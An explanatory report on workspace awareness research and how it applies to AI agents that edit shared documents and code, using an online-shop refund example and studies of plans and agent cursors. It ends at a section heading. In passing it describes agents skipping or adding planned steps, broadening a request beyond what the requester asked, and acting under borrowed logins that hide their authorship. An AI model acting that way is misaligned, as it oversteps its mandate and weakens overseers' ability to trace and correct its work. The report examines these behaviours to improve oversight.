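# How teams stay aware of what AI agents change in shared work

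## What is workspace awareness, and why do AI agents make it a problem again?

Workspace awareness is a person's up-to-the-moment understanding of what someone else is doing in a shared workspace, such as a document, a drawing canvas or a code repository (the store of a software project's files and their earlier versions). People around a table get most of it without trying, because they can see where a colleague's hands are and hear the scissors. People who work together over a network get only what the software passes on, and since the early 1990s researchers have studied what it should pass on and how. AI agents now work in the same documents and repositories. Much of the older research applies to them too, with the large exception that it started from a shortage of information, whereas agents produce too much.

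### Groupware and the idea of awareness

The research developed around groupware, which Ellis, Gibbs and Rein (1991) defined as computer systems that support a group of people in a common task and give them an interface to a shared environment. By this definition, a time-sharing computer hardly counts as groupware, because its many users each pursue a separate task. Email also ranks low, because it gives people few cues about a shared environment. Groupware is "real-time" when it supports people who are active at the same time. The wider field, computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), studies how groups work and how technology can help them. Irene Greif and Paul Cashman coined that term for a workshop in 1984.

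Ellis and colleagues complained that the information systems of their day went to great lengths to keep users apart. Two designers with a shared engineering database could seldom edit parts of the same object together and see each other's changes. They had to check the object out, check it back in, and tell each other what they had done. By contrast, their outline editor, GROVE, let everyone see and edit everything at the same time by default, and it showed pictures of the people present along the bottom of the window.

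*Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) examines how people use information about each other's work. It describes awareness as an understanding of other people's activities that provides "a context for your own activity". A co-author who knows what the others are writing can judge whether a new paragraph helps the whole document or repeats something. To do this, the co-author needs to know both the content of the others' work and its character, meaning what kind of contribution it is and how it matters to the group.

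Their evidence came from a study, run with Judy and Gary Olson, of designers using a shared text editor called ShrEdit. Groups of three, who had worked together before, sat in separate places with an audio or video link and had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed post office that would stay open around the clock. ShrEdit did very little to help them stay aware of each other's work. It showed each person's text as they typed but not their cursor, and it assigned no roles. The designers still coped well. They watched each other type, agreed on who would work on which part of the document, and talked when they needed to know more. When one asked another what he was doing, the other said, "I'm down in the fax stuff." Afterwards, though, they complained about the missing cursors.

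Dourish and Bellotti drew on the tapes of four groups and did not compare ShrEdit with an editor built on other principles. So the study establishes that small, talkative groups can manage on very simple awareness information, and not that this is the best way to provide it. The argument they built around the study has lasted better than the numbers might suggest. Other systems of the time asked people to write their awareness information up, for example in an "edit log" that described each change, or gave each person a fixed role such as author or reviewer. A role reveals roughly what a colleague may be up to but nothing about the content. A written log has other drawbacks:

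- The writer does the work and the rest of the group gets the benefit.
- The writer has to guess what the readers need, and may guess wrong about how much detail they want or which changes matter to them.
- The information arrives when the sender chooses to send it, which may not be when a reader has a use for it.

Their alternative was "shared feedback", in which the software automatically collects information about activity and displays it in the workspace, where people can look at it when they need it. They thought this would also help people who arrive later. Their example was the change bar, a mark in the margin beside altered text, which they suggested could also show who made the change and what kind of change it was. Dourish later argued that awareness information is useful even in single-user software.

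### Gutwin and Greenberg's framework

Almost a decade later, *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) narrowed the idea to the definition that opened this account, an up-to-the-moment understanding of "another person's interaction with the shared workspace". This means awareness of a person acting in the workspace, so knowing about the workspace alone does not qualify. The term also excludes knowing which colleagues are in the office today or whose turn it is to speak.

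They also deliberately limited their scope to groups of two to five people working at the same time from different places, mostly making or arranging things. The workspace is a flat, medium-sized surface, like a whiteboard or a page layout, with objects that people can see and move. Within those limits, they sorted workspace awareness into answers to who, what, where, when and how questions.

Groupware made awareness hard to maintain even in a setting this small. Gutwin and Greenberg gave the example of a shared whiteboard program on which two people have scrolled to different parts of a drawing. The program represents each person only as a pointer and carries no sound, so neither can tell where the other is working without asking. Screens and mice convey only a fraction of what people can see and hear when they share a room. Actions on a computer also produce less information than physical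 ones, and many programs did not display even the little information they had.

To decide what awareness software should restore, researchers looked at how people stay aware of each other's work when they share a physical workspace. Much of this awareness comes from *consequential communication*, the information people pick up from watching someone work, without that person meaning to send it. For example, when an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever on the first officer's side, the movement lets the first officer know that the gear is going down, even if the first officer was not paying attention. In one study of flight crews, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at a partner's display while the partner was operating it.

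*Feedthrough* is the information people get from an object when someone else changes it. At the air traffic control centre in Calgary, the departures controller cannot follow everything the arrivals controller does. But when an aircraft's status on the display changes from "approaching" to "landed", the departures controller can work out what the arrivals controller has been doing. Feedthrough works even when the person who made the change is out of sight or has already left.

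*Intentional communication* is information that people send on purpose, by speech, gesture or message. In a newspaper-layout task that Gutwin and Greenberg observed, participants kept describing their actions aloud ("I'm going to cut this article"), often to nobody in particular. Controllers on the London Underground communicate less directly, with curses and bits of song, and their colleagues still get the information they need.

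People use workspace awareness to anticipate each other's moves and offer help at the right moment, among other things. Its most important use for this report is managing *coupling*, or how closely people are working together. Gutwin and Greenberg measured coupling by how much work one person can do before needing discussion, instruction or some action from another. Two authors drafting separate chapters are loosely coupled, and become tightly coupled when they sit down over one disputed sentence. The ShrEdit designers moved between these states constantly and unpredictably. Awareness lets people choose when to switch. In a financial dealing room, for example, dealers wait to speak until a colleague has finished writing out a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. Without such cues, people interrupt at bad moments or miss chances to work together.

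### Situation awareness

Gutwin and Greenberg treated workspace awareness as a special case of *situation awareness*, which researchers in military aviation had long studied as a pilot's grasp of what is going on around the aircraft. Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. A pilot sees the altimeter falling, understands that the aircraft has left its assigned height, and predicts a conflict with traffic below. The same levels apply in a shared document, where someone might see a colleague's cursor in a budget table, realise that the colleague is replacing last year's figures, and expect the chart on the next page to change.

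A person can fail at any level. They might never see the cursor, or they might see it and mistake the edit for a spelling correction. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, across a range of fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits on that awareness.

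People also have to keep renewing their awareness. Gutwin and Greenberg borrowed the psychologist Ulric Neisser's model of perception as a cycle, in which what people already know directs where they look, and what they find there changes what they know. A pilot who expects another aircraft notices small variations in the sky that someone not expecting one would miss.

Workspace awareness is situation awareness of other people's actions in a shared workspace. People who work with others have to keep track of the collaboration as well as the task. According to Gutwin and Greenberg, a jet pilot misses needed information because there is more than anyone can take in. People sorting slides together could easily take in everything about each other, but the software doesn't show them enough. Gutwin and Greenberg therefore directed designers to the lower two levels of situation awareness, and above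 all to getting useful information onto the screen.

### From too little information to too much

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human input between them. People who work with an agent are in a position much closer to the pilot's than to the slide sorter's.

The software that runs an agent can keep a *session log*, a step-by-step record of the messages, tool calls and results in one run. A *diff* shows the differences between two versions of a file. Agents that write code often deliver it as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes with a written description, which someone reviews before merging it into the project. An *activity feed* lists events from one or more people or agents in chronological order. Together, these records are much more complete than those groupware designers had in the 1990s.

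AI agents produce more text than people can easily follow. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that a single user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words from its model Claude. Agents also write several times faster than people read. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. These developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was working on which feature. All 14 came from one research organisation and half were doctoral interns, so the interviews cannot show how common such lapses are, but they do show that experienced users have them even with the logs open.

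*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the details of an agent's activity are scattered across components that may change or disappear, so a reviewer may have too much to read and still lack the relevant part. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that anyone who supervises many agents can watch only some of what they do and has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny.

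Overload is not wholly new to groupware. Ellis and colleagues mentioned it in 1991 as an effect of electronic mail, along with early filters for relieving it. The excess information now comes from a different source. Shared feedback was supposed to save people the work of reporting on themselves, but agents' work takes almost no effort to report because software can record every step. Automatic collection, the remedy of 1992, now contributes to the problem. The obvious response is to have the agent write a short summary of its changes, but this brings back two of the drawbacks that Dourish and Bellotti found in the edit log. The summary's author has to guess what each reader needs, and the reader gets only what the author selected.

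A person can read the record and still not understand it. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw on CSCW research in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* to argue that access to the same information does not give people and agents a shared basis for action. A plan can remain unchanged in a repository after the team has stopped regarding it as current, and an agent will keep following it. In Endsley's terms this is a failure to understand, which a longer log will not fix. The argument is based on two studies of teams and the researchers' own working practice, and nobody has yet tested the resulting framework on new cases. Neisser's cycle also suggests that someone who hands work over and comes back an hour later will have much less idea what to look for in the record than someone who has followed the work.

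The old framework has to be extended somewhat to cover agents, because its definition concerns another *person's* interaction with the workspace and assumes that everyone is present at once, while agents often work when nobody is watching. Earlier groupware had already included an agent. The toolkit of Ellis and colleagues had a rule-based agent called Liza, which suggested changes during a session and appeared as an android among the participants' portraits whenever it joined. More recently, *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the framework to design an agent that shows its position on the canvas of the design program Figma. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) connects the framework to a testbed in which people and agents edit shared material without taking fixed turns.

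Designers of such systems also face some of the original shortage of information. An agent has no hands or eyes for a colleague to watch, so designers have to add any consequential communication, such as a moving cursor. Feedthrough remains, because changes to a file are visible whether a person or an agent made them. Language models produce intentional communication most readily, and it makes up much of the glut. A shared document can therefore be as uninformative as the whiteboard of the 1990s while the session log runs to thousands of words. A colleague who opens the document the next morning may find three new paragraphs with no sign of where they came from, because the full explanation is in a log that only the person who started the agent can open.

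## Which questions about an agent's work does a team need answered?

A colleague who finds three unexplained paragraphs in a document wants to know who wrote them, who asked for them, and whether anything else changed. Gutwin and Greenberg's framework divides the who, what, where, when and how of a colleague's work into finer questions, and calls the knowledge that answers each one an element. Most of these questions still make sense when an AI agent does the work, but some split into several, and a team may have to look in different places for the answers.

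Suppose five people run an online shop: a manager, a lawyer, a billing engineer, a help-desk lead and an accountant. On Tuesday afternoon the manager tells an agent to cut the refund period from 30 days to 14. The agent edits the policy document, changes the billing code and rewrites eleven of the help desk's reply templates. The other four learn of the change whenever they next come across it.

The table below lists the framework's elements, starting with those about the present. The last column shows what each element becomes in a case like this.

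| Category | Element | Question about a colleague | What it becomes for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who (present) | Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Whether a run is in progress, waiting or due to start, and how many there are |
| | Identity | Who is that? | Which agent, which model version, which run |
| | Authorship | Who is doing that? | Which agent made the change, through which account, at whose request |
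| What (present) | Action | What are they doing? | The current tool call, in plain words |
| | Intention | What goal is that action part of? | The request and the agent's stated plan |
| | Artifact | What object are they working on? | The file, record or template it is editing |
| Where (present) | Location | Where are they working? | The place in that file, or several places at once |
| | Gaze | Where are they looking? | What it is reading now |
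| | View | What can they see? | What it has read so far in this run |
| | Reach | Where can they reach? | Its permissions |
| How (past) | Action history | How did that operation happen? | The tool calls that led to one change |
| | Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | Earlier versions, with each change marked as a person's or an agent's |
| When (past) | Event history | When did that event happen? | When the agent made each edit, and when the edit took effect |
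| Who (past) | Presence history | Who was here, and when? | A list of runs, each with its requester |
| Where (past) | Location history | Where has a person been? | Every file it opened, including those it left alone |
| What (past) | Action history | What has a person been doing? | An account of the whole run |

Gutwin and Greenberg used "action history" for both how a single operation happened and everything a person has been doing. Some rows, such as artifact, apply to agents with almost no change, but the rows about "who" are harder to apply.

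### Who made the change?

When people work together at a table, they can see at a glance who made a change, because whoever moves a card also decided to move it. An agent's change has at least four possible authors: the agent, the version of the model that runs it, the account it works through and the person who asked for the change.

Suppose the shop's agent edits the policy document through the manager's login, saves the code change as a commit (a recorded set of changes) under its own name, and edits the templates through helpdesk-bot, an account that two other automations also use. The document's history then lists the manager as the author of a clause the manager has never read. The code history lists the agent, and the template history lists only helpdesk-bot, so the team can't tell from it which of the three programs made the edit.

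Agents commonly work through a user's login. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, warn that nobody can then reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's own. They want to replace the borrowed login with delegation, so that an agent proves what someone has allowed it to do and stays identifiable as separate from that person. They also note that the main login standards assume one user authorising one application, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team.

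*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three causes for failing to trace an agent's action to an accountable person: shared accounts such as helpdesk-bot, agents that serve several people without a record of who asked for each task, and identity systems that never link the agent to an owner. It argues that existing standards can close all three gaps. Commits come closest to providing a full trace. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, commits from its coding agent, Copilot, name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and the commit message links to the session log.

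*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by attribution completeness, the fraction of actions for which one can recover the whole chain from the user to the service that carried out the action. The shop's policy edit, commit and eleven template edits make thirteen actions. Only the commit has a full chain, so completeness is one in thirteen, even though every edit has some name attached.

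*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this problem the "attribution gap". Every login is valid, but nothing leads back to a task that a person authorised. The paper cites a survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It infers that, if the sample is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions everywhere except in one old help-desk tool also falls outside the 28%.

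Even a complete chain does not show who decided what. The manager asked for 14 days and said nothing about orders that customers had already placed, and the agent chose to change the rule for every order. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to name the chain of people and agents behind an action, the agent that planned it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority in force and the constraints checked. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether someone delegated a decision to the agent or the agent made it by itself.

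*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a simpler rule, attributing every action to the delegation under which it ran, whether or not the person intended the action. Under this rule, the change to existing orders is attributed to the manager's request. This is sensible for deciding who is accountable, but a lawyer who sees only "requested by the manager" will assume that the manager chose to change those orders.

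The model version is worth recording because the "same" agent can behave differently from one occasion to the next. As Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, someone may have updated the agent's model, instructions or tools, sometimes without the users' knowledge. An agent's name is therefore a weaker guide to its behavior than the name of a human colleague whose habits the team has known for years.

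Some of the people who would have to read all this argue against showing it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* calls for contributors to add a tag with the name of the AI tool and its model version. In *coding-assistants*, a proposed change to that rule, Brauner suggested a plain note that a language model had helped. He argued that this would still prompt reviewers to look carefully, without a "slew of metadata". Corbet, in *coding-assistants*, signed off a patch that reduces the name and version to "LLM". That is enough for a reviewer deciding how closely to check a change, but the version should stay in the record, even if it isn't shown on screen, because anyone trying to learn why last month's edits were good and this month's are bad will need it.

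Programmers have a related problem with individual lines of code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that git blame, the usual command for finding who last changed a line, cannot distinguish a person's change from an AI's. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a draft specification, also called *Agent Trace*, that labels each contribution human, AI, mixed or unknown. If the billing engineer corrects the agent's code, the result is labeled "mixed", but that label alone does not show who made any remaining mistake.

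### When is an agent present?

Groupware of the 1990s showed who was present by listing the people logged in. A colleague on the list could change something at any moment and was also available to answer questions, but an agent may be able to do only one of these.

An agent that has finished its task can stay on the list for days without changing anything until someone gives it another. A scheduled agent may be absent from the list all day. It may then start at two in the morning to check that the policy, code and templates agree, and overwrite a sentence that the help-desk lead corrected by hand. GitHub's cloud sessions keep running after the person who started them closes their laptop. A follow-up message takes effect only after Copilot finishes its current tool call, so even a busy agent isn't available in the way a busy colleague is.

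If the manager's agent starts two copies of itself, one sub-agent for the code and another for the templates, the shop can count them all as one participant or as three. The accountant needs to know only that one request is under way, but the billing engineer, who may want to stop the work on the code and let the templates continue, needs to see them separately. The records described in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* support both counts, because they show which agents acted under one delegation and which actions came from sub-agents.

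The most useful way to show an agent's presence is to show its runs in progress, grouped by the request that started them. For a scheduled agent, the team should also see when the next run will start, so that people can plan their own edits around it.

### What has it read, and what could it change?

Gaze and view were among the hardest elements to capture when collaborators were people. Designers drew rectangles around the part of a drawing that each person had on screen, and some video systems showed where people were looking. This information is easier to get for an agent, because files reach the model through tool calls and software can log each call, whereas teams have no comparable record of every page a colleague has looked at.

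A list of what the agent read is most useful for finding what it did not read. The shop has twelve templates that mention refunds. Eleven contain the words "30 days", and the twelfth promises a refund "within a month". The agent searched for "30 days", so it never opened the twelfth. A reviewer cannot find this omission in a diff, which shows only what changed, but can find it by comparing the list of templates the agent opened with all twelve.

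An agent can read a file without the file affecting its later work. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plan to Action* that language models have known difficulty attending to earlier material as a run fills up with file contents, error messages and previous reasoning. A list of the files an agent read is therefore good evidence that it could not have taken other files into account, but weaker evidence that it used the files on the list.

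Reach has the opposite problem, since it leaves no trace until an agent uses it. Gutwin and Greenberg observed that people can sometimes change things they cannot currently see, and that a drawing of the whole workspace could show each person's reach. An agent's reach is a set of permissions, and the policy document gives no sign of them. The shop's agent can edit every document the manager can, because it uses the manager's login. It may also be able to reply to customers through helpdesk-bot, which would take it outside the shared workspace. Even a complete session log can omit all of this, because it records only what the agent did.

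*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations specify each agent's permissions and not run it under shared credentials or those of the person it serves. *SARC* adds that in a chain of delegation, an action has only the authority that everyone in the chain shares. If the manager may edit the policy but not the billing code, an agent working for the manager may not edit the code either, even if the agent's own account allows it. Teammates can then estimate what an agent may do from what they know about the person who started it.

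### How far does a written plan reveal the future?

Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their tables. They reasoned that software can determine the past and present from people's perceptible actions, whereas beliefs about the future require inference and prediction, which designers were unlikely to be able to support. They did not apply this strictly. In the main table, "intention" refers to the goal an action is part of, but in a later list of interface techniques it refers to what the other person is going to do, and they suggest marking the objects that someone intends to work on.

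Air traffic controllers in Calgary anticipate the regional controller's next action. When an incoming aircraft appears at the edge of the radar screen, they often move the cursor over it before the regional controller hands it over, because they have seen the same procedure many times.

When an agent writes a plan before it starts, everyone on the team can read what it is going to do. The shop's agent lists four steps: read everything that mentions the refund period, make the edits, run the billing tests, and report. The team still has to infer whether the agent will follow the plan.

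Liu and colleagues studied this question for agents that fix software bugs. Their standard plan was to find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They analysed 21,120 runs by agents built on four language models, under eight settings that included shortened, extended and reordered plans and no plan. The plan was text in the agent's instructions, and the software did not enforce it. At each step, the model chose an action based on everything in its context.

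Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- the share of planned phases that occur at all;
- the share that occur in the right relative order;
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that the agent either planned or performed, which falls when the agent adds something.

The score is the cube root of their product, so a low value on one fraction lowers the whole score. Suppose the shop's agent reads, edits and reports but never runs the tests, and it also archives the old templates, which its plan did not mention. The first two fractions are 3/4 and the third is 4/5, which gives a score of about 0.77. That is fairly high for a run that skipped the tests, which is a reason to show people the missing step itself.

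The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases but often left some out or changed their order. Devstral-small kept to the planned phases and their order but added work of its own. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Agents without a plan followed routines from training that resembled the standard plan to varying degrees. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all the models.

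Some departures from the plan were harmless or even helpful. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easier problems, where the bug report often contained enough information. In other cases, a model wrote a faulty test while following the plan and got stuck trying to satisfy it. It fixed the same bug when it had no plan, though it may have seen the solution in training.

These rates do not carry over to an agent that writes its own plan for a refund policy, because the researchers supplied the plans and the four models are old by the standards of late 2026. The more general finding still applies: a model may not follow a plan in its context. Lou and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general, which revise their path in response to what they find, so the path is not fixed when someone gives the instruction.

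A written plan therefore justifies adding questions about the future to the framework, provided the display keeps the plan separate from evidence of progress. Software should tick off "run the billing tests" when a test run appears in the log, not when the agent reports that it has finished. People who have worked with an agent for a while may also learn its routines, much as the Calgary controllers learned the handover, and predict that it will skip a step listed in the plan. That knowledge may go out of date when the agent's model changes.

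### Which elements deserve screen space?

Gutwin and Greenberg wanted designers to give some elements more attention than others, and offered two tests for choosing. The first is how closely people interact, which determines how specific the information should be. The second is how often an element changes, which determines how often the display has to change. An element that never changes may need no display. If everyone always works in an assigned part of the workspace, for example, designers have little reason to show locations.

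The first test has a different result for each member of the shop. The billing engineer, who works in the same file as the agent, needs to know which lines it is changing. The accountant, who never opens that file, needs only one sentence about the work. A single display for the whole team will be too detailed for the accountant or too vague for the engineer.

The second test needs some adjustment for agents, because an agent's current action can change every few seconds, too fast for most people to use the information. The file it is editing and its current step in the plan change more slowly, so they are better candidates for permanent space. A live cursor shows the faster changes, and whether it helps is a separate question.

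The requester, the account, the permissions and the model version change least often, and may stay the same for a whole run. If people don't know one of these constants, it should appear when the run starts, and again if it changes. By the second test it could be left off the screen, but in Gutwin and Greenberg's example the group can ignore locations because everyone already knows the assignments, whereas nobody has told the accountant what the agent can access. The model version can be handled in a similar way, with a notice when it changes and otherwise an entry in the record.

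Only four things therefore need to be visible at all times: whether a run is active or waiting for someone, who asked for it, what it is editing, and which step it has reached. The list of what the agent reads and its individual tool calls can be one click away.

People who arrive after the run need different elements depending on what they are about to do. Here is what each member of the shop might need to know about the refund change on Wednesday morning.

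| Member | About to | Elements needed most | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Call the job finished | Presence, intention, action history | The run has ended. All three places have edits. The billing tests in the plan never ran. |
| Billing engineer | Merge the code | Authorship, action, artifact | At the manager's request, the agent changed the number of days in the refund check, which also applies to existing orders. |
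| Lawyer | Publish the policy | Authorship, artifact history | The agent wrote the new clause through the manager's login. The manager did not ask for it to cover existing orders. |
| Help-desk lead | Answer customers | View, location history, event history | Eleven templates changed on Tuesday afternoon. The agent never opened the twelfth, which still says "within a month". |
| Accountant | Revise the refund forecast | Event history, reach | The new billing rule takes effect when the engineer merges it. The agent has no permission to issue refunds. |

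The help desk is already telling customers they have 14 days, while the billing system still allows 30. Anyone who sees only their own row will miss this conflict, so everyone's screen should show when each of the three edits takes effect until those times match.

### Do these elements belong together?

The sixteen rows may not be parts of one thing, although they look like it. Schmidt (2002), in *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, doubted that awareness was a single thing even among people. He noted that researchers used the word for general knowledge, mutual monitoring and the exchange of instant messages, and often didn't specify what people were aware of. Schmidt concluded that awareness did not denote a set of related practices and was "hardly a concept any longer" (quoted in Tenenberg, Roth and Socha, 2016, *From I-Awareness to We-Awareness in CSCW*). Schmidt and Randall (2016), in *Preface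 to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'*, found that the field was still nowhere near a consensus.

The table addresses part of this complaint, because every row names something to be aware of. The objection that the word covers unrelated practices is more serious. In the shop, the authorship row alone is used for three of them. The lawyer uses it to find out who must answer for the clause, the engineer to find out whom to ask about the code, and the help-desk lead to decide how carefully to check the wording. If the row gives the manager's name, the lawyer has what they need, but the help-desk lead will wrongly assume that the manager wrote the templates.

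Schmidt later separated awareness as attention, or noticing things, from awareness as heed. Skilled workers heed their colleagues because they know the work (they "know the drill," as he put it), and so they know what the others could, should and would not be doing. The lawyer knows that the billing engineer would never reword a policy clause. Nobody in the shop knows the agent in this way, and a filled-in table does not change that.

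An agent's lack of a body makes this worse. *Configuring Awareness* examines how people shape their actions so that colleagues will notice something they might otherwise miss, without being interrupted. Toni Robertson, whose work Tenenberg and colleagues discuss, adds that people whose bodies are visible to others can also see who is looking.

Tenenberg and colleagues argue that close cooperation depends on this kind of mutual knowledge, in which each person knows that the other knows. They use an example from the philosopher John Searle. Strangers in a park who run to the same shelter when it rains may make exactly the same movements as dancers who converge on it during an outdoor performance, but only the dancers are doing something together. Someone who saw only the movements could not tell the difference. By the same reasoning, even a perfect display of an agent's actions would not establish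 that it was working with the team.

Lou and colleagues also point to agents' lack of social obligation. Shared norms and accountability don't constrain agents in the way they constrain human teammates. A colleague who announces a plan has partly committed to carrying it out and will usually warn the others before dropping a step, while an agent's plan is closer to a prediction of what it will do.

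*Implications of We-Awareness to the Design of Distributed Groupware Tools* (Greenberg and Gutwin, 2016) replies to Tenenberg and colleagues that groupware provides no awareness unless someone programs it in. Designers therefore have to ask what information is crucial, how to capture it, what gets lost in the process and how to show it to others. This was already true for people working in distant offices, and the problem is harder with agents, which have no bodies. A list of elements is still useful because it shows what someone has to build.

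On this reading, an element belongs in the mapping when somebody's next decision depends on it. The mapping does not treat an agent as a colleague or require the sixteen elements to form a single state of mind. Choosing elements this way is also the best answer to Schmidt, because it ties each one to a particular practice, as the shop's second table does by starting from what each person is about to do.

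A display can't create obligations, so they need a different remedy. If an element used to identify someone who owed the team an answer, the agent's version must also identify a person. The Linux kernel's rules do this by allowing only humans to add the line that certifies a contribution, and whoever adds it takes full responsibility for the code. The shop could similarly name the manager as the requester of the new clause and the lawyer as its approver, and list the agent separately as its writer.

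None of the sixteen elements covers what the other party knows about one's own work, perhaps because people in the same room can usually tell. Suppose the help-desk lead had left a note on Monday asking everyone to leave the templates alone until Friday. The lead would expect a colleague who changed one anyway to explain why. If the agent changed one, the lead would first have to check the list of what it read, which is the only place to find out whether it opened the note.

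## Do live cursors and status signs help people follow an agent?

A presence indicator, such as a named cursor or an avatar, shows on screen that someone is active in a shared workspace and where. The ShrEdit designers complained that they could not see each other's cursors, which shared editors now commonly show. Some AI agents have cursors too, and two experiments have tested them with users. Many participants liked seeing where the agent was working, but it is much less certain that the cursor helped them keep up with the agent's changes. This is partly because an agent does not need a cursor, so someone has to make up what the cursor does.

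### How a shared editor shows where people are

When several people open a document, their programs exchange small messages about what each person is doing. Yjs is a software library for building shared editors, and its *Awareness* documentation describes one common arrangement. Each program keeps a short record of its user's state, with a counter. Whenever the state changes, the program raises the counter and sends the record to the others, which keep the version with the higher count. If a program receives nothing from another for 30 seconds, it marks that user as offline, so every program has to resend its record regularly even if nothing has changed.

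Developers can put any data they like in the record. Yjs' *Adding awareness* explains that editors commonly include a cursor position, a name and a colour, and draw the cursor in that colour with the name above it. Liveblocks handles this traffic for other companies' apps, and its documentation page *Presence* describes two more signs. For a selection, the app shares the identifier of the item someone has clicked on, and everyone else sees an outline around that item. For a typing indicator, the app shares a value that switches to "true" at a keystroke and back to "false" one second after the last keystroke. An avatar shows only that someone is connected, so it needs no position.

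Live cursor services typically send one position update every 50 to 80 milliseconds, according to React.js Examples' *Perfect interpolation for multiplayer cursors*. A cursor drawn only at those positions would jump across the screen, so the receiving program fills in the gaps, for instance with the spring or curve animations that Liveblocks' *How to animate multiplayer cursors* recommends. Even for a human colleague's cursor, the path shown between reported positions is therefore a guess.

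These signs help only people who are looking at the time. According to Tiptap's *Awareness*, the documentation for another editor toolkit, awareness data has no history of updates, so a colleague who comes back from lunch can't use it to see where anyone's cursor has been.

### What designers have to invent for an agent

When a person works, the browser reports each mouse movement and keystroke, so their activity is recorded almost automatically. An agent changes a document through tool calls, such as a command to replace the fourth paragraph with new text. The command contains a location but no movement towards it, so a programmer has to create any consequential communication, meaning the information people pick up by watching someone work.

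Liveblocks offers developers a function that adds an agent to the list of connected users, so the app's existing cursors, avatars and typing indicators display it as they would a person. In one example, the developer's code sets the agent's selection to a form field and sets "typing" to true, even though nobody is pressing any keys. Both settings expire after 60 seconds. This removes an agent that has crashed, but the code has to keep renewing the settings while the agent works.

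A second example from Liveblocks shows that such a sign may convey little. The code displays an avatar that expires after 30 seconds, requests a paragraph from a language model, inserts the whole paragraph at once and then removes the avatar. Teammates see no activity between the avatar's appearance and the finished paragraph. If the model takes 40 seconds, the avatar disappears ten seconds before the paragraph arrives, because the code never renews it.

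Developers can also show visible activity with no work behind it. tldraw's *Manually update user presence*, a code sample for a drawing tool, puts a fictitious colleague on the canvas by writing a presence record by hand. The colleague has a cursor and a chat bubble whose message appears letter by letter over one second. It is only a demonstration, but it uses the same kind of record as a real collaborator's cursor.

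Anyone who gives an agent a cursor therefore has to decide how the cursor moves between edits, how fast the agent types, and what the cursor does while the model is computing.

### Codellaborator

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, an experimental code editor with an agent built on GPT-4. The agent could step in without being asked, for example when the user ran the program, pasted several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. It had a caret, which marked its position in the text, and a separate cursor meant to show its "attention". To rewrite a block of code, the agent selected the old lines with its cursor and deleted them, and the new code appeared as if someone were typing it. A thought bubble beside the cursor showed the agent's status in an emoji and a few words, such as "Writing code...". A purple highlight marked the added code and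 faded after five seconds.

Eighteen computer science students each completed three small Python projects, one with each version of the editor, with up to 30 minutes per project. They then rated their experience from 1 to 7. Here are the average ratings for awareness of the agent's actions and for disruption.

| Version | Awareness | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts only when asked | 6.56 | 1.56 |
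| The agent also acts unasked, with no visible presence | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| The agent also acts unasked, with cursor, caret, thought bubble and threaded chats | 5.44 | 3.78 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that the presence signs and threaded chats reduced disruption and improved awareness. The average ratings point in that direction, but the two versions that acted unasked did not differ significantly in either disruption or awareness. The study also can't separate the effect of the cursor from that of the chats, which let users attach a conversation to a particular line of code, because the full version added both.

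The interviews give better support for the cursor. Eight of the 18 students said the agent's presence in the editor made them more aware of its actions, intentions or processes. One liked seeing which part of the file the agent was focusing on, and another could clearly tell whose turn it was to write. In the version without these signs, one student found the collaboration chaotic because nothing showed which code the agent had modified. But four students found the agent's presence distracting, and two thought it took up too much of the screen.

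The version without a cursor, in which the agent waited for a request, had the highest average for awareness. People who have just asked for a change know roughly what is coming and when. When an agent acts unasked, a cursor may give people some of that knowledge.

These ratings also measure how aware people *felt*. The students did not respond to 138 of the agent's 398 unprompted interventions, and Pu and colleagues do not separate the ones students ignored from the ones they didn't notice. A student who never noticed an intervention had no reason to rate their awareness lower because of it.

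### A cursor that pretended to read

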